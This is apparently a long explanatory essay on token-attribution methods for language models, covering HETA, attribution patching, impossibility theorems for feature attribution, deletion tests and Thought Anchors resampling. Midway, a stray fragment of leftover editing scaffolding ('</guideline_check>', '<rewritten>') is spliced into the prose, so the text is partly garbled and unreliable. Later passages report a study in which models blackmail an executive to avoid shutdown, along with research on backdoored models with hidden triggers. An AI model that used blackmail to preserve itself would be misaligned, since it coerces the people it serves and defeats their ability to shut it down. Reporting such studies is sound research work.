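HETA scored highest in all 18 comparisons, which covered three models and three datasets. The tests blank out parts of each token's embedding according to the importance score the method gave that token, as in the evaluation of ReAGent. On one measure for the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, HETA scored 10.3 and the next best method scored 2.05. Removing any of HETA's three parts made the results worse. Pramanik and colleagues acknowledge that HETA needs more time and memory than the other methods. For Llama 3.1 70B, they calculated second derivatives in only the last six layers.

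### An alignment score above its maximum

Pramanik and colleagues also built a dataset of 2,000 texts to test whether the scores highlight the right evidence. Each text joins part of a story to a science passage and ends with a question about the science. One text contains a story about a woman who returns to her village after a storm, an explanation of photosynthesis, and a question about where in a plant photosynthesis takes place. The words that support the answer, "leaves", are all in the science passage. GPT-4o and GPT-5 Thinking marked the relevant words, although the paper sometimes describes the labels as human annotations.

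The measure, Dependent Sentence Attribution (DSA), adds up the scores of the important tokens in the science passage and subtracts those in the story:

$$\mathrm{DSA} = \sum_{i \in \text{science}} s_i - \sum_{j \in \text{story}} s_j$$

According to the paper, the scores for each paragraph are first normalised to sum to one. HETA's scores are never negative, so its DSA should lie between −1, if all the credit goes to the story, and 1, if it all goes to the science passage. But the paper reports values from 4.25 to 5.10 for HETA, which are impossible under this definition. A method with negative scores could exceed 1, since 3 and −2 sum to one and differ by 5.

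The reported figures must therefore come from a different normalisation or scale. If every method was scored the same way, HETA may still be better than ReAGent, which scored between 3.35 and 3.78. But we cannot tell from a value of 5.10 what share of the credit went to the right passage.

### From a small change to another word

A word can't be changed by a tiny amount, the way an income can change from 60,000 dollars to 60,001. If two embeddings have the same length and are at right angles, the distance between them is 1.41 times that length, so replacing one with the other is a larger step than shrinking it to zero.

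The first-order estimate for replacing token $i$, with embedding $e_i$, by a token with embedding $e_r$ is

$$f(\text{new text}) - f(\text{old text}) \approx \nabla_{e_i} f^\top (e_r - e_i)$$

*Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) uses this approximation to estimate how much each token contributes to a reward model's score for an answer. The estimate takes a single backward pass for the whole answer, whereas actually substituting the tokens would take one run per token.

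A gradient-based estimate of an attention weight can fail when a replacement changes the raw score by a large amount. Suppose a model divides its attention between two tokens, and "missed" gets a weight of 0.88 because its raw score is 2 points higher than the other token's. If replacing "missed" lowered that score by 0.1, the gradient would predict the new weight almost perfectly. If replacing it with "made" lowered the score by 4, the gradient would predict a weight of 0.46, but the true weight would be 0.12.

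Most of the direct evidence on such errors comes from research on models' internals. In activation patching, researchers replace a vector inside the model with the corresponding vector from another prompt and measure the effect. Attribution patching estimates that effect with the formula above, using the internal vector in place of the embedding. Swapping a word replaces the model's first vectors in the same way, so this evidence is relevant to word swaps, although their errors could be larger or smaller.

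The agreement between estimated and real effects varies a lot. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared the two for connections between parts of a model and found an R² of only 0.27. The estimates tended to be about twice as large as the real effects. For one connection with an unusually large estimate, the researchers moved gradually from the original value to the replacement and found that the effect levelled off, so the initial slope overestimated the full effect.

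*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared estimated and real effects in two models that control robots from images and written instructions. The correlation was 0.946 for GR00T N1.7 and 0.089 for π0.5, which is not significantly different from zero. Although these models produce actions instead of text, the result shows that good agreement in one model does not guarantee it in another.

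In *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (2026), the estimates were much more accurate. The researchers shrank the vector of one token at one layer and measured the fall in the log-probability of the answer. They tested this on eight solutions to maths problems by Qwen2.5 1.5B. In the quarter of cases with the largest effects, the median effect was within about 10% of the prediction, though a median can hide large errors in individual cases. Shrinking one vector at a time is also a favourable test. For the product $ab$, the gradient exactly predicts the effect of shrinking $a$ alone, but not the effect of changing both $a$ and $b$.

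Freezing parts of the model can improve estimates for large changes, even though it makes them worse for small ones. At $u = 2$, the ordinary derivative of Swish predicts that the output will fall by 2.18 if $u$ drops to zero, while the frozen version predicts the correct 1.76. If $u$ drops only to 1, the ordinary derivative is closer. *RelP* (2025) applies a related idea to patching by running the model normally but changing the rules for the backward pass. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) explains that this is meant to approximate real patching better, and *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists RelP among the methods that make it easier to find the parts of a model responsible for a behaviour.

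*Interpreting Model Reasoning through Behavioral Counterfactuals* (2026) compared individual tokens' Integrated Gradients scores with the effects of ablating them, using ten responses each from Gemma 4 E4B and a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. The correlation was lower when the comparison included every token. The researchers suspect this is because most tokens have low scores, so noise affects the result more.

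The effect of replacing a token depends on the new word, which also limits how well any single score for that token can predict the effect. *RIFT* (2026) scores tokens from attention weights without using gradients, and its scores had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.68 with the effects of real replacements. For comparison, the paper also measured how well the effect of one random replacement predicted the effect of another for the same token. RIFT's scores reached 77% to 96% of that agreement. A gradient-based linear approximation can in principle do better because it takes the new word's embedding into account, but the gradient's norm cannot.

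*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of research on models' internals, treats gradients as a quick way to select candidates for real interventions. *When Attribution Patching Lies* describes Guided-AP, a method that measures a few effects exactly and uses the errors in their estimates to correct the remaining estimates. For a 500-token prompt, an analyst could use one backward pass to choose 20 words, then replace each with several alternatives. This would miss any word whose gradient is close to zero because of saturation, so the analyst should also replace some words with low scores.

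## Whether an importance score can be checked

The bank can check an importance score against its formula. A method that credits income with 10 points when the formula gives 5 is wrong. Nobody can do this for a language model, because no list of true importances exists. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) calls the evaluation of scores for open-ended text "inherently ill-posed" for this reason. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence. They check whether the scores have certain mathematical properties, remove the words that score highest, compare methods with one another, or plant a cause in advance and see which methods find it.

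### Equal scores, opposite behaviour

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022), Blair Bilodeau, Natasha Jaques, Pang Wei Koh and Been Kim examined what an analyst can infer about a model from scores with good mathematical properties. The paper, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024, covers methods that are complete and linear. Completeness means the same as it does for Integrated Gradients, except that the theorem also allows an average over several baselines. A method is linear if its scores for a sum of simpler functions are the sums of its scores for those functions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

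The theorem states that for moderately rich classes of models, which include neural networks, such scores can be no better than random guessing for inferring how a model behaves. Examples of such inference include determining how small changes to an input affect the output, identifying features that a model should not rely on, and recourse, which means telling an applicant what to change to get a better decision.

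Three lenders that use only an income rating show the idea. The applicant has a rating of 1 and the baseline is 0.

| Lender | Formula | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Importance of income | Effect of a slightly higher income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $x$ | 0 | 1 | +1 | Score rises |
| B | $3x$ up to 0.5, then $2 - x$ | 0 | 1 | +1 | Score falls |
| C | $2 - 3x$ up to 0.5, then $x$ | 2 | 1 | −1 | Score rises |

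With only one input, completeness fixes its importance, so every complete method gives these numbers. An analyst who sees +1 can't tell lender A from lender B, so any rule for turning scores into advice has to treat them alike. If the rule predicts a rise with probability $q$, it is right with probability $q$ for lender A and $1 - q$ for lender B, so it can't be right more than half the time for both.

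The general proof uses the same idea. It leaves the model unchanged near the input and alters it farther away, where the changes affect the scores but not the behaviour the analyst is asking about. Linearity makes this possible for each feature separately. The class of models has to include functions that bend in this way. The bank's formula can't bend, so a score of +5 for an above-average income does show that a higher income would help.

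This worst-case result proves that these methods fail on some models, but not how often a trained model resembles lender B. The theorem shows that satisfying its two conditions does not guarantee useful answers. SHAP satisfies both, so the theorem is not a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable conditions at once, as Sarpong and Commey summarise it.

The theorem also concerns continuous inputs, such as incomes or the coordinates of an embedding, and a word is either in the prompt or not. The same problem can arise with words, though. Here are the log-probabilities of "negative" for the review "not good", first in the model from the earlier example and then in another one:

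| Words present | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| neither | −3 | −3 |
| "not" | −2 | −0.5 |
| "good" | −4 | −2.5 |
| both | −1 | −1 |

In both models, the Shapley values are 2 for "not" and 0 for "good". But deleting "good" from the full review lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.37 to 0.14 in the first model and raises it from 0.37 to 0.61 in the second. An analyst therefore can't predict the effect of this deletion from the Shapley values.

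### Running the model instead

The theorem limits what an analyst can learn from the scores alone. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly, and they find that this can work better than many complex attribution methods. Raising the applicant's income rating to 1.1 is enough to distinguish the lenders, because lender A's score rises to 1.1 and lender B's falls to 0.9.

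An analyst might want to know whether a language model's recommendation to refuse a loan depends on the word "missed". The analyst can replace the word with randomly chosen alternatives that fit the sentence and see whether the recommendation changes. If at least 10% of the alternatives would change it, a random sample of 30 alternatives will include at least one that does with a probability of about 96% or more.

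This test covers only one word at a time. An analyst with a 500-word prompt often doesn't know which word to test, and trying 30 alternatives for every word would take 15,000 runs. Attribution can still help choose which words to test, although the theorem doesn't guarantee that the important ones will be among them.

### When the scores do not add up

Completeness can fail in practice even for a method that is complete in theory. For Integrated Gradients, completeness requires the output to change smoothly along the path from the baseline to the input. A mixture-of-experts model such as OLMoE violates this condition because a router sends each token to a few sub-networks, and the selection can change abruptly along the path.

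Suppose a router sends inputs below 1 to an expert that returns $x$, and all other inputs to an expert that returns $x + 3$. As the input increases from 0 to 2, the output rises from 0 to 5. The gradient is 1 on both sides of the switch, so Integrated Gradients gives the input a score of 2 and misses the jump of 3. Calculating the gradient at more points does not help, because the jump has no gradient.

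Giang Nguyen measured this error in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*. The residual for the generated tokens $t$ is

$$\frac{\sum_t \big|\sum_i A_i^{(t)} - (f_t(x) - f_t(x'))\big|}{\sum_t \big|f_t(x) - f_t(x')\big|}$$

where $A_i^{(t)}$ is the score of input token $i$, $f_t$ is the logit of generated token $t$, and $x'$ is the baseline. For the router above, the residual is 3/5, or 60%. Over 60 questions to OLMoE, the median was 56% with 20 points along the path, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. (It can exceed 100% when a coarse average overshoots the true change.)

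Nguyen then made the router keep the experts it had chosen for the real input. With this change, the median residual fell from 37% with 50 points to 17% with 200, and at 200 points the residual was lower than before the change for 57 of the 60 questions. The same program was accurate to within 0.001% on a linear model, so a programming error is unlikely. Short trials with two other mixture-of-experts models, Qwen1.5-MoE and Mixtral, also gave a large, erratic residual that changed substantially when the routing was frozen.

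Freezing also changes what the scores explain. If the second expert handles every input in the example, the output at the baseline is 3 instead of 0, and Integrated Gradients correctly accounts for the rise from 3 to 5. The scores have the right sum only because they leave out the effect of switching between experts. A detached Jacobian involves a similar choice of what to freeze.

In the masked-diffusion model Steerling, which has no such switches along the path, the residual mostly shrank as the number of points grew. For one version, it was 26% with 128 points and 18% with 256. For another, it was 13% with 2,048. The two designs differ in many other ways, so Nguyen does not attribute the contrast only to how they generate text.

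Nguyen also notes, correctly, that the impossibility theorem does not apply to Integrated Gradients on OLMoE, because the method is not complete on that model. This means only that the theorem does not prove the method can fail there, which is no reason to expect its scores to succeed.

The rankings were useful despite the residual. Nguyen removed up to 12 tokens in order of importance, then restored tokens in the same order, and compared the results with five random orders. Integrated Gradients rankings did better than random ones for 91% of generated tokens on removal and 78% on restoration. The size of the residual was only weakly related to this advantage, with rank correlations of −0.26 and −0.22.

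Scores can be far too small and still be in the right order. If removing one word lowers a logit by 5 and removing another lowers it by 1, scores of 2 and 0.5 account for less than half of the total effect but rank the words correctly. A method that assigned the whole effect to the first token would produce scores with the correct sum, but they wouldn't show which words mattered. The order is enough for choosing which words to examine, but measuring how much a word contributed requires the sum to be right.

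Doing better than random is a weak test, however. The most recent tokens often strongly influence the next one, so a rule that always ranked them first might also pass. Nguyen's figures show that the rankings contain some information, but not how much.

### Tests that reward their own definition

Nguyen's removal and restoration tests are usually called deletion and insertion. In a deletion test, the analyst removes tokens one at a time, starting with the highest score, and records the output after each removal. In an insertion test, the analyst starts with every token removed and restores them in the same order. If the ranking is good, the output should fall quickly in the first test and recover quickly in the second. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) uses a shorter version that replaces either the most important tokens or all the others with zero vectors and measures the probability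 of the correct next token.

For a whole answer, the output can be the typical probability of its tokens. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses

$$f(X) = \exp\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\right)$$

where $X$ is the altered input and $y_1, \dots, y_n$ is the original answer. For "payments last year", with token probabilities of 0.84, 0.3 and 0.6, this gives 0.53. The paper then rescales the results to run between 0 and 1 and ignores any movement in the wrong direction. If removing one token lowers the rescaled value to 0.4 and removing the next raises it to 0.7, the test records 0.4 both times. It therefore misses cases in which a highly ranked token was evidence against the answer.

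These tests favour methods that define importance by removal. If a method scores each word by how much the probability falls when a zero vector replaces it, the word whose replacement lowers the probability most ranks first, and the test replaces that word first. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) acknowledges that a method called Value Zeroing should in theory be the upper bound on deletion and insertion tests that measure changes in probability, because the method measures the same effect directly.

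The guarantee covers only the first removal. A method that removes one sentence at a time ranks both sentences about the plant that closed in May near the bottom. A better method would rank them at the top, since removing both changes the answer.

An analyst can also search directly for the ranking that does best on the test, instead of using an importance method. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021), Hase, Xie and Bansal searched for sets of words that do well on two measures. Sufficiency is the model's loss of confidence when only the selected words remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the loss when the selected words are removed, so higher is better. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that this kind of search is possible for every such measure. Explanations from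 its search matched or beat those from LIME and other existing methods.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) defines a token's influence as the effect of removing it, and trains a method to predict that effect from attention weights with little computation. A removal test suits this purpose because it measures how close the estimate comes to the quantity the researchers want. The test's circularity is a problem when researchers treat a win as evidence that one method describes the model's reasoning better than another method with a different aim. ReAGent, which scores tokens by replacing them, came first in 17 of 18 average results on tests that blank out parts of embeddings, and came close in the other.

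The way the test removes words also matters. *ICE* (2026) compared importance scores with random ones under different ways of removing tokens, including deletion and replacement with other text. The choice changed the results by up to 44 percentage points. In 18 of 56 English-language setups that used deletion, the scores did worse than random ones ("anti-faithful"). Replacement can make an important word look unimportant, because the new text may contain some of the same information. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) found a similar sensitivity in tests of which internal parts of a model produce a behaviour.

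### When methods disagree

Attribution methods often rank the same words differently. Sarpong and Commey cite low correlations between the methods' rankings, and they add that evaluations on the same benchmarks have disagreed about which method is the most faithful.

The best method can also change with the model. Zhao and Shan reported removal results on a scale where random scores get 0. LIME's average for comprehensiveness was 3.47 on a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters, second only to ReAGent. On the 1.3-billion-parameter version of OPT, a family of language models from Meta, LIME's average was −1.43, the lowest of all the methods. So a good result for LIME on one model does not justify using it on another.

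Two methods can disagree and both be correct. For the lender that uses the smaller of two ratings, Integrated Gradients assigned the whole point to income and Shapley values split it evenly, and both calculations were correct. But if two methods estimate the same quantity, such as the effect of deleting each word, and get different results, at least one is inaccurate. The analyst can find out which by deleting the words.

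Agreement between methods is also weak evidence that a score is correct, because the methods can share an error. For the phrase "not good", Shapley values and the unweighted linear surrogate both gave "good" a score of 0, and neither showed the effect of deleting that word.

### Planting the answer

There is no list of true importances to check a score against, but researchers can build a case in which they know the cause. Zhao and Shan used prompts with a planted clue and distraction. One prompt mentions arriving in Tennessee, adds a sentence about a phone call with a husband, and ends with "I was staying in my favorite city,". GPT-2 continues with "Nashville" with or without the sentence about the call. A good method should select "Tennessee" and nothing from that sentence.

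The researchers took the highest-scoring words from each method for a GPT-2 model with 354 million parameters. The last column gives the comprehensiveness results for the same model and dataset, where 0 again means random:

| Method | Selection includes the clue | Selection avoids the distraction | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAGent | 93% | 71% | 4.01 |
| Average attention | 94% | 71% | −0.23 |
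| Integrated Gradients | 99% | 50% | 1.83 |
| Gradient × input | 47% | 47% | 1.79 |
| Attention rollout | 36% | 93% | 0.49 |

ReAGent and average attention score almost the same on the planted clue, but on the removal test ReAGent does far better and average attention does no better than random. Attention rollout, which combines attention weights across layers, is best at avoiding the distraction but also usually misses the clue. A researcher could reach opposite conclusions about attention depending on which measure the paper reported.

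The planted clue is not a perfect standard either. GPT-2 makes the same prediction without the phone call, so that sentence isn't necessary, but it may still have changed the probability of "Nashville". A separate search procedure also set how many words each method could select, and it may have suited some methods better than others.

` text if the title requires one, and it doesn't.
</guideline_check>

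<rewritten>
A known source is harder to arrange for longer answers. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* matches facts in a table with sentences in a generated biography and treats the matches as a "quasi-ground truth". A match shows that a fact could have come from the table, but not that it did, because a fact about a well-known person may also have been in the model's training data.

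*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) avoids this problem by training language models on documents about invented facts, which the models could have learned only from those documents. The task was to trace an output to training documents rather than to words in a prompt, but the researchers found a defect relevant to both tasks. Gradient-based scores were diluted across irrelevant tokens, and changing the loss, the quantity whose gradient the method uses, concentrated them on the relevant ones. The researchers could tell that this was an improvement only because they already knew which documents contained the facts.

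Others have trained a model to react to a particular word. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) found that Integrated Gradients concentrates on such a word, but it still describes attribution as "only correlational" and bases its conclusions on interventions. *LLM Forensics* (2026) gives a reason for this caution. In a model with a hidden trigger for French output, some late-layer features can receive high gradient scores because they help produce the French words, even though changing them does not control the triggered behaviour.

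Planted causes also tend to be simple, like the hidden instructions that ContextCite found. These tests do not cover a judgement that depends slightly on each of 50 sentences.

### Which definition of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) described the underlying difficulty in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, before most of these tests existed. They wrote that a faithful explanation accurately represents the reasoning behind a model's prediction, but that researchers have no consistent, formal definition of faithfulness. Researchers instead design tests for the properties they think a good explanation should have, and the tests vary from paper to paper.

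Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing people find an explanation. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when a model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because they would trust the model more when the highlighting looked sensible, but the highlighting would have nothing to do with the model's reasoning. They therefore advise against using human ratings, user performance or human labels as evidence of faithfulness. Their argument counts against gSMILE's comparison with hand-marked keywords and the survey of FeatureSHAP's users. It applies less to the invented facts, because there the researchers controlled what the model could have learned instead of guessing what it ought to use.

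Most tests, they argue, depend on one of three assumptions:

- Two models that always make the same predictions reason in the same way.
- A model that makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly about them.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

Deletion tests assume that each word contributes independently to the prediction, which is false whenever words interact, as in "not good". It is also open to dispute whether a method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models that make identical predictions. Researchers who study models' internals want different explanations when, asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, one model infers that Dallas is in Texas and the other has memorised "Austin".

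Jacovi and Goldberg think explanations can still be evaluated, by asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular kind of input. They call a strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn", because an explanation is simpler than the model and a determined critic will always find a case where the two differ. LIME's results on GPT-2 and OPT illustrate why the question has to be this specific.

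Nguyen takes their paper to imply that an evaluation has meaning only relative to the definition it assumes. For generated text, Nguyen adds that the test should change only the parts of the input that could receive credit, keep everything else fixed, and measure the same number that the scores explain. If only the English sentence could receive credit for "noir", the test should leave "Le chien est" in place. If the scores explain the original translation, the analyst should recalculate that translation's probability after each deletion instead of letting the model write a new one.

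Many rankings of attribution methods are hard to interpret because the methods explain different things. If one method explains a single token and another explains a whole answer, a shared test will suit one of them better, and that method may rank higher because of it. Researchers can fairly compare methods that pass Nguyen's rule for the same question, but they should also compare those methods with direct testing. If a method uses 1,000 runs of the model to estimate which deletions matter, researchers should compare its estimates with the results of actually making 1,000 deletions.

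## What an explanation of a generated answer would require

A deletion test can show that removing a word changes an answer. Whether that explains the answer depends on what the user wants to know. Philosophers of science have debated for decades what counts as an explanation.

### A contrast, a change and a range

Bas van Fraassen's *The Scientific Image* (1980) treats an explanation as an answer to a question of the form "why this rather than that?" For example, "Why did Adam eat the apple?" could mean why Adam ate it rather than someone else, or why he ate an apple rather than some other fruit. These two questions need different answers even though they are about the same event.

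Peter Lipton argued around 1990 that the answer to a "why this rather than that?" question should cite a cause of what happened that has no counterpart in the alternative. One of his examples is paresis, a disease that develops in a small share of people with untreated syphilis. Jones's syphilis is a good explanation of why he got paresis rather than Smith, who never had syphilis, but a poor explanation of why Jones got paresis at all, since most people with syphilis never do.

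Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan. Missed payments may explain why it didn't recommend approval, while a complete application may explain why it didn't ask for more documents. A score for the probability of the refusal doesn't separate these contrasts. Yin and Neubig separate them for a single token by comparing it with a foil, the token the model could have produced instead, but a user usually wants to contrast whole answers.

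When a model samples its output at random, the same prompt can lead to a refusal in one run and an approval in the next. The words in the prompt can't explain this difference, because they were the same in both runs. They can only explain why refusals are common rather than rare.

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) adds the idea of an intervention. On his account, an explanation has to show how the outcome would have differed if the cause had been different. An intervention must affect the outcome only through the cause it changes. Deleting "missed" from a sentence breaks this rule because it also damages the grammar, so replacing "missed two payments" with "made every payment" is better.

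For Woodward, an explanation has to hold over some range of changes, but not everywhere. A spring stretches in proportion to the weight on it until the weight is too heavy, and the rule is useful below that point. Similarly, the missed payments might lead to a refusal for applicants who earn 40,000 dollars but not for those who earn 200,000. An explanation of a generated answer therefore needs a stated contrast, a change that someone could make, and a range over which the claim holds.

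### The content of an answer and its exact wording

Someone who asks why a model recommended a refusal usually doesn't care whether it wrote "I would decline this application" or "This loan should not go ahead". The probability of a piece of content $c$ is the sum over all answers that have that content:

$$P(c \mid x) = \sum_{y\,:\,\text{content}(y) = c} p(y \mid x)$$

No one can list all these answers, but an analyst can estimate their total probability by generating many answers and counting the refusals. The probability of one exact wording can fall from 2% to 0.2% while the probability of a refusal stays at 95%.

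One recent method explains an exact wording very carefully. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, compare the probability of a response $r$ under the full prompt $p$ with its probability when the value of one prompt token is unknown:

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_t B(t)\, P(r \mid p_{\mu \to t})}$$

Here $p_{\mu \to t}$ is the prompt with token $t$ at position $\mu$, and $B(t)$ is the probability of $t$ at that position given the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts only from left to right, so the researchers compute $B(t)$ with Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of $t$ after the earlier tokens by the probability of the later tokens after $t$, then scaling the results to sum to one.

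Suppose the other words make "missed" 50% likely, "made" 30% and "skipped" 20%, and the response has a probability of 0.4 with "missed", 0.01 with "made" and 0.35 with "skipped". The denominator is 0.273, so "missed" scores log(0.4/0.273) = 0.38. The analyst doesn't have to choose a baseline, because the model supplies the alternatives and their weights.

As with sampled replacements, though, a word that is easy to guess gets a low score. The denominator always includes the original token, so $A_\mu$ can't exceed $-\log B(p_\mu)$. If the other words make "missed" 90% likely, its score can't be higher than 0.11. The sum also covers the whole vocabulary, so with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a 30-token prompt requires three million altered prompts. Shilpika and colleagues suggest restricting the sum to the most likely replacements instead.

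The researchers tested eight models on seven prompts. One prompt contained a passage about the Cassini space probe and asked for its launch year. Llama 3.2 1B began its response with "1997?" and then commented on the grammar of the sentence. Part of the label "Passage" had a negative score, so the researchers replaced the label with "Sentence", and the model began its new response with "The answer is 1997." The score helped them find a prompt that produced a more coherent response. But both responses give the same year, so the score of "Passage" doesn't explain why the model gave 1997.

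### Comparing many new answers

Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, let the wording vary. Their method, Distribution-Based Sensitivity Analysis, needs no log-probabilities and works as follows:

1. Ask GPT-4 for close substitutes for a word in the prompt.
2. Generate a set of answers to the original prompt and another set to each altered prompt. The published code uses 40 answers per prompt, and the experiments use a temperature of 1.
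3. Turn every answer into a vector with an embedding model, so that answers with similar meanings are close together.
4. Measure the energy distance between the two sets, which is $2A - B - C$. Here $A$ is the average distance between an original answer and a new one, and $B$ and $C$ are the average distances within each set.
5. Shuffle the answers between the sets 500 times and count how often chance alone produces a distance at least as large.

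If $A$ is 0.30, $B$ is 0.20 and $C$ is 0.24, the energy distance is 0.16. The shuffling is necessary because the energy distance is above zero even when the word has no effect. This happens because the averages within each set include the distance from each answer to itself, which is zero. For example, if any two different answers are 0.2 apart on average, whichever sets they come from, the energy distance with 40 answers per set is about 0.01.

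In a clinical example about a patient with heart failure, none of the five highest-scoring words had a significant effect. Rauba and colleagues take this to confirm that the model is stable. However, a substitute such as "breathlessness" for "dyspnea" leaves the patient with the same symptom, so the test measures sensitivity to phrasing. To learn whether the recommendation depends on the symptom, a doctor has to replace it with a different symptom.

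The method can also hide an effect, because it averages the p-values over all substitutes for a word. If one substitute changes the answers drastically and has a p-value of 0.001, while two others have 0.5 and 0.6, the average is 0.37. The averaging could therefore miss a case like the one that motivates the example, in which a single word had altered a diagnosis at a hospital.

The paper also compared the word rankings of seven models on the clinical prompt. The rank correlations between pairs of models ranged from −0.07 to 0.44. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 it was only 0.14, although the paper describes this pair as more closely aligned. At least on this prompt, one model's list of important words is therefore a poor guide to another's.

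Energy distance combines every difference between the answers, including tone and length. If the user only wants to compare one specific thing, such as how often the answers recommend a refusal, it's simpler to count the answers that do. With 40 answers, the standard error of that percentage can be as large as eight percentage points, so detecting small effects requires more answers.

### Shapley values with random answers

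An analyst could count answers and use Shapley values to divide the resulting number among the words. But *llmSHAP* (2025) points out that Shapley values assume the same input always gives the same output. Their usual guarantees may therefore fail when a model samples its answers.

Suppose two words, $a$ and $b$, have no effect at all, and the model recommends a refusal half the time whatever the prompt contains. The analyst runs each combination once and records 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else:

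| Words present | Result |
|---|---|
| neither | 0 |
| $a$ | 1 |
| $b$ | 0 |
| both | 1 |

The Shapley value of $a$ is 1 and that of $b$ is 0. They add up to the difference between the last row and the first, so completeness holds. But $a$ should have scored zero because it has no effect, and the two words should have scored equally because they are interchangeable. If the analyst also generated a new answer each time the formula used one, instead of reusing the four results, even the sum could be wrong.

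The guarantees hold again if the value of each combination is the *probability* of a refusal, which is a fixed number, but the analyst has to estimate it. With 100 sampled answers for each of the four combinations, each score in this example has a standard error of 0.05, so a word with no effect will often score 0.05 or −0.05. Using the log-probability of a fixed answer as the value avoids random draws, but the scores then again explain only one exact wording.

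### Replacing a step in the reasoning

A user may also want to know which step in a model's reasoning led to its answer. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure this by replacing a sentence and letting the model continue from there. For sentence $S_i$, they generate 100 continuations that keep it and 100 that start just before it, where the model writes some other sentence $T_i$. They discard cases in which $T_i$ means nearly the same as $S_i$ and compare the final answers:

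$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\,\big\|\,p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the final answer after $S_i$ and $A'$ is the final answer after a different sentence. If 80% of runs reach the right answer with $S_i$ and 30% do without it, and all other runs reach the same wrong answer, the importance is 0.58.

In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. Each base-16 digit corresponds to four binary digits, so the model's most likely answer was at first 20. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, only three digits, so the correct answer is 19. The share of correct final answers rose sharply at sentence 13, which set out a plan to convert the number to decimal first.

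An older test, which interrupts the model and makes it answer immediately, did not show that sentence 13 was important. At that point the model had a plan but hadn't done the calculation. More generally, the interruption test ranked calculations highest, whereas resampling gave more importance to sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step. Both results can be correct, because a calculation may be necessary for the answer but almost certain to follow once the model has chosen the plan.

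The evidence comes from 20 reasoning traces by a distilled DeepSeek-R1 model with 14 billion parameters. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten maths problems that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. The traces averaged 144 sentences, so analysing a typical one takes around 14,000 continuations. The researchers also blocked later tokens from attending to a sentence and measured the effect on each later sentence. These effects had an average rank correlation of only 0.20 with the resampling results. The researchers consider this substantial, given that the two methods measure partly different things and resampling is noisy.

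The idea in a replaced sentence may also reappear later. If the model would have proposed converting to decimal two sentences later anyway, removing sentence 13 changes little. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore keep resampling until the idea no longer appears, then measure the effect on the outcome. They tested four models in a scenario where an email assistant can blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down. Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect, with a divergence of about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had larger effects.

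The result for self-preservation is more convincing than the result for the plan. To measure the plan's effect, the researchers select continuations in which nothing similar to it reappears. A continuation that never mentions sending a threatening email is unlikely to end in blackmail, almost by definition, so some of the plan's measured importance comes from the selection.

Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences that expressed doubt or ethical concerns. Handwritten sentences barely changed the rate of blackmail. When the researchers sampled sentences from the model at that point and picked those with the intended meaning, the rate fell much further, in some cases by 100%. Handwritten sentences often had no influence on the text that followed, or the model soon wrote something that overrode them. Naturalness may not explain the whole difference, because a sampled sentence may also be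 more specific to the situation. But a handwritten edit that has no effect is weak evidence that the idea in it doesn't matter.

### What this particular answer would have been

These methods explain how often a model gives an answer. A rejected applicant may want to know whether a different prompt would have turned that particular refusal into an approval. To find out, the analyst has to change the prompt and keep the random draws the same.

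A program can draw a token by adding a random number to every logit and choosing the highest total. If each random number is $g_j = -\log(-\log u_j)$, where $u_j$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, each token wins with exactly its softmax probability. These numbers are called Gumbel noise. In the earlier example, the logits after "The applicant missed two" were 4, 2 and 1. Suppose a change to the prompt lowers the logit of "payments" to 3:

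| Candidate | Noise | Total with the original prompt | Total with the changed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| "payments" | 0.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| "deadlines" | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| "meetings" | −0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The model wrote "payments". With the same noise, it would have written "deadlines" after the change, though with other noise it might have written "payments" both times. The change lowers the probability of "payments" from 0.84 to 0.67, so about 21% of the runs that produced "payments" would have produced something else.

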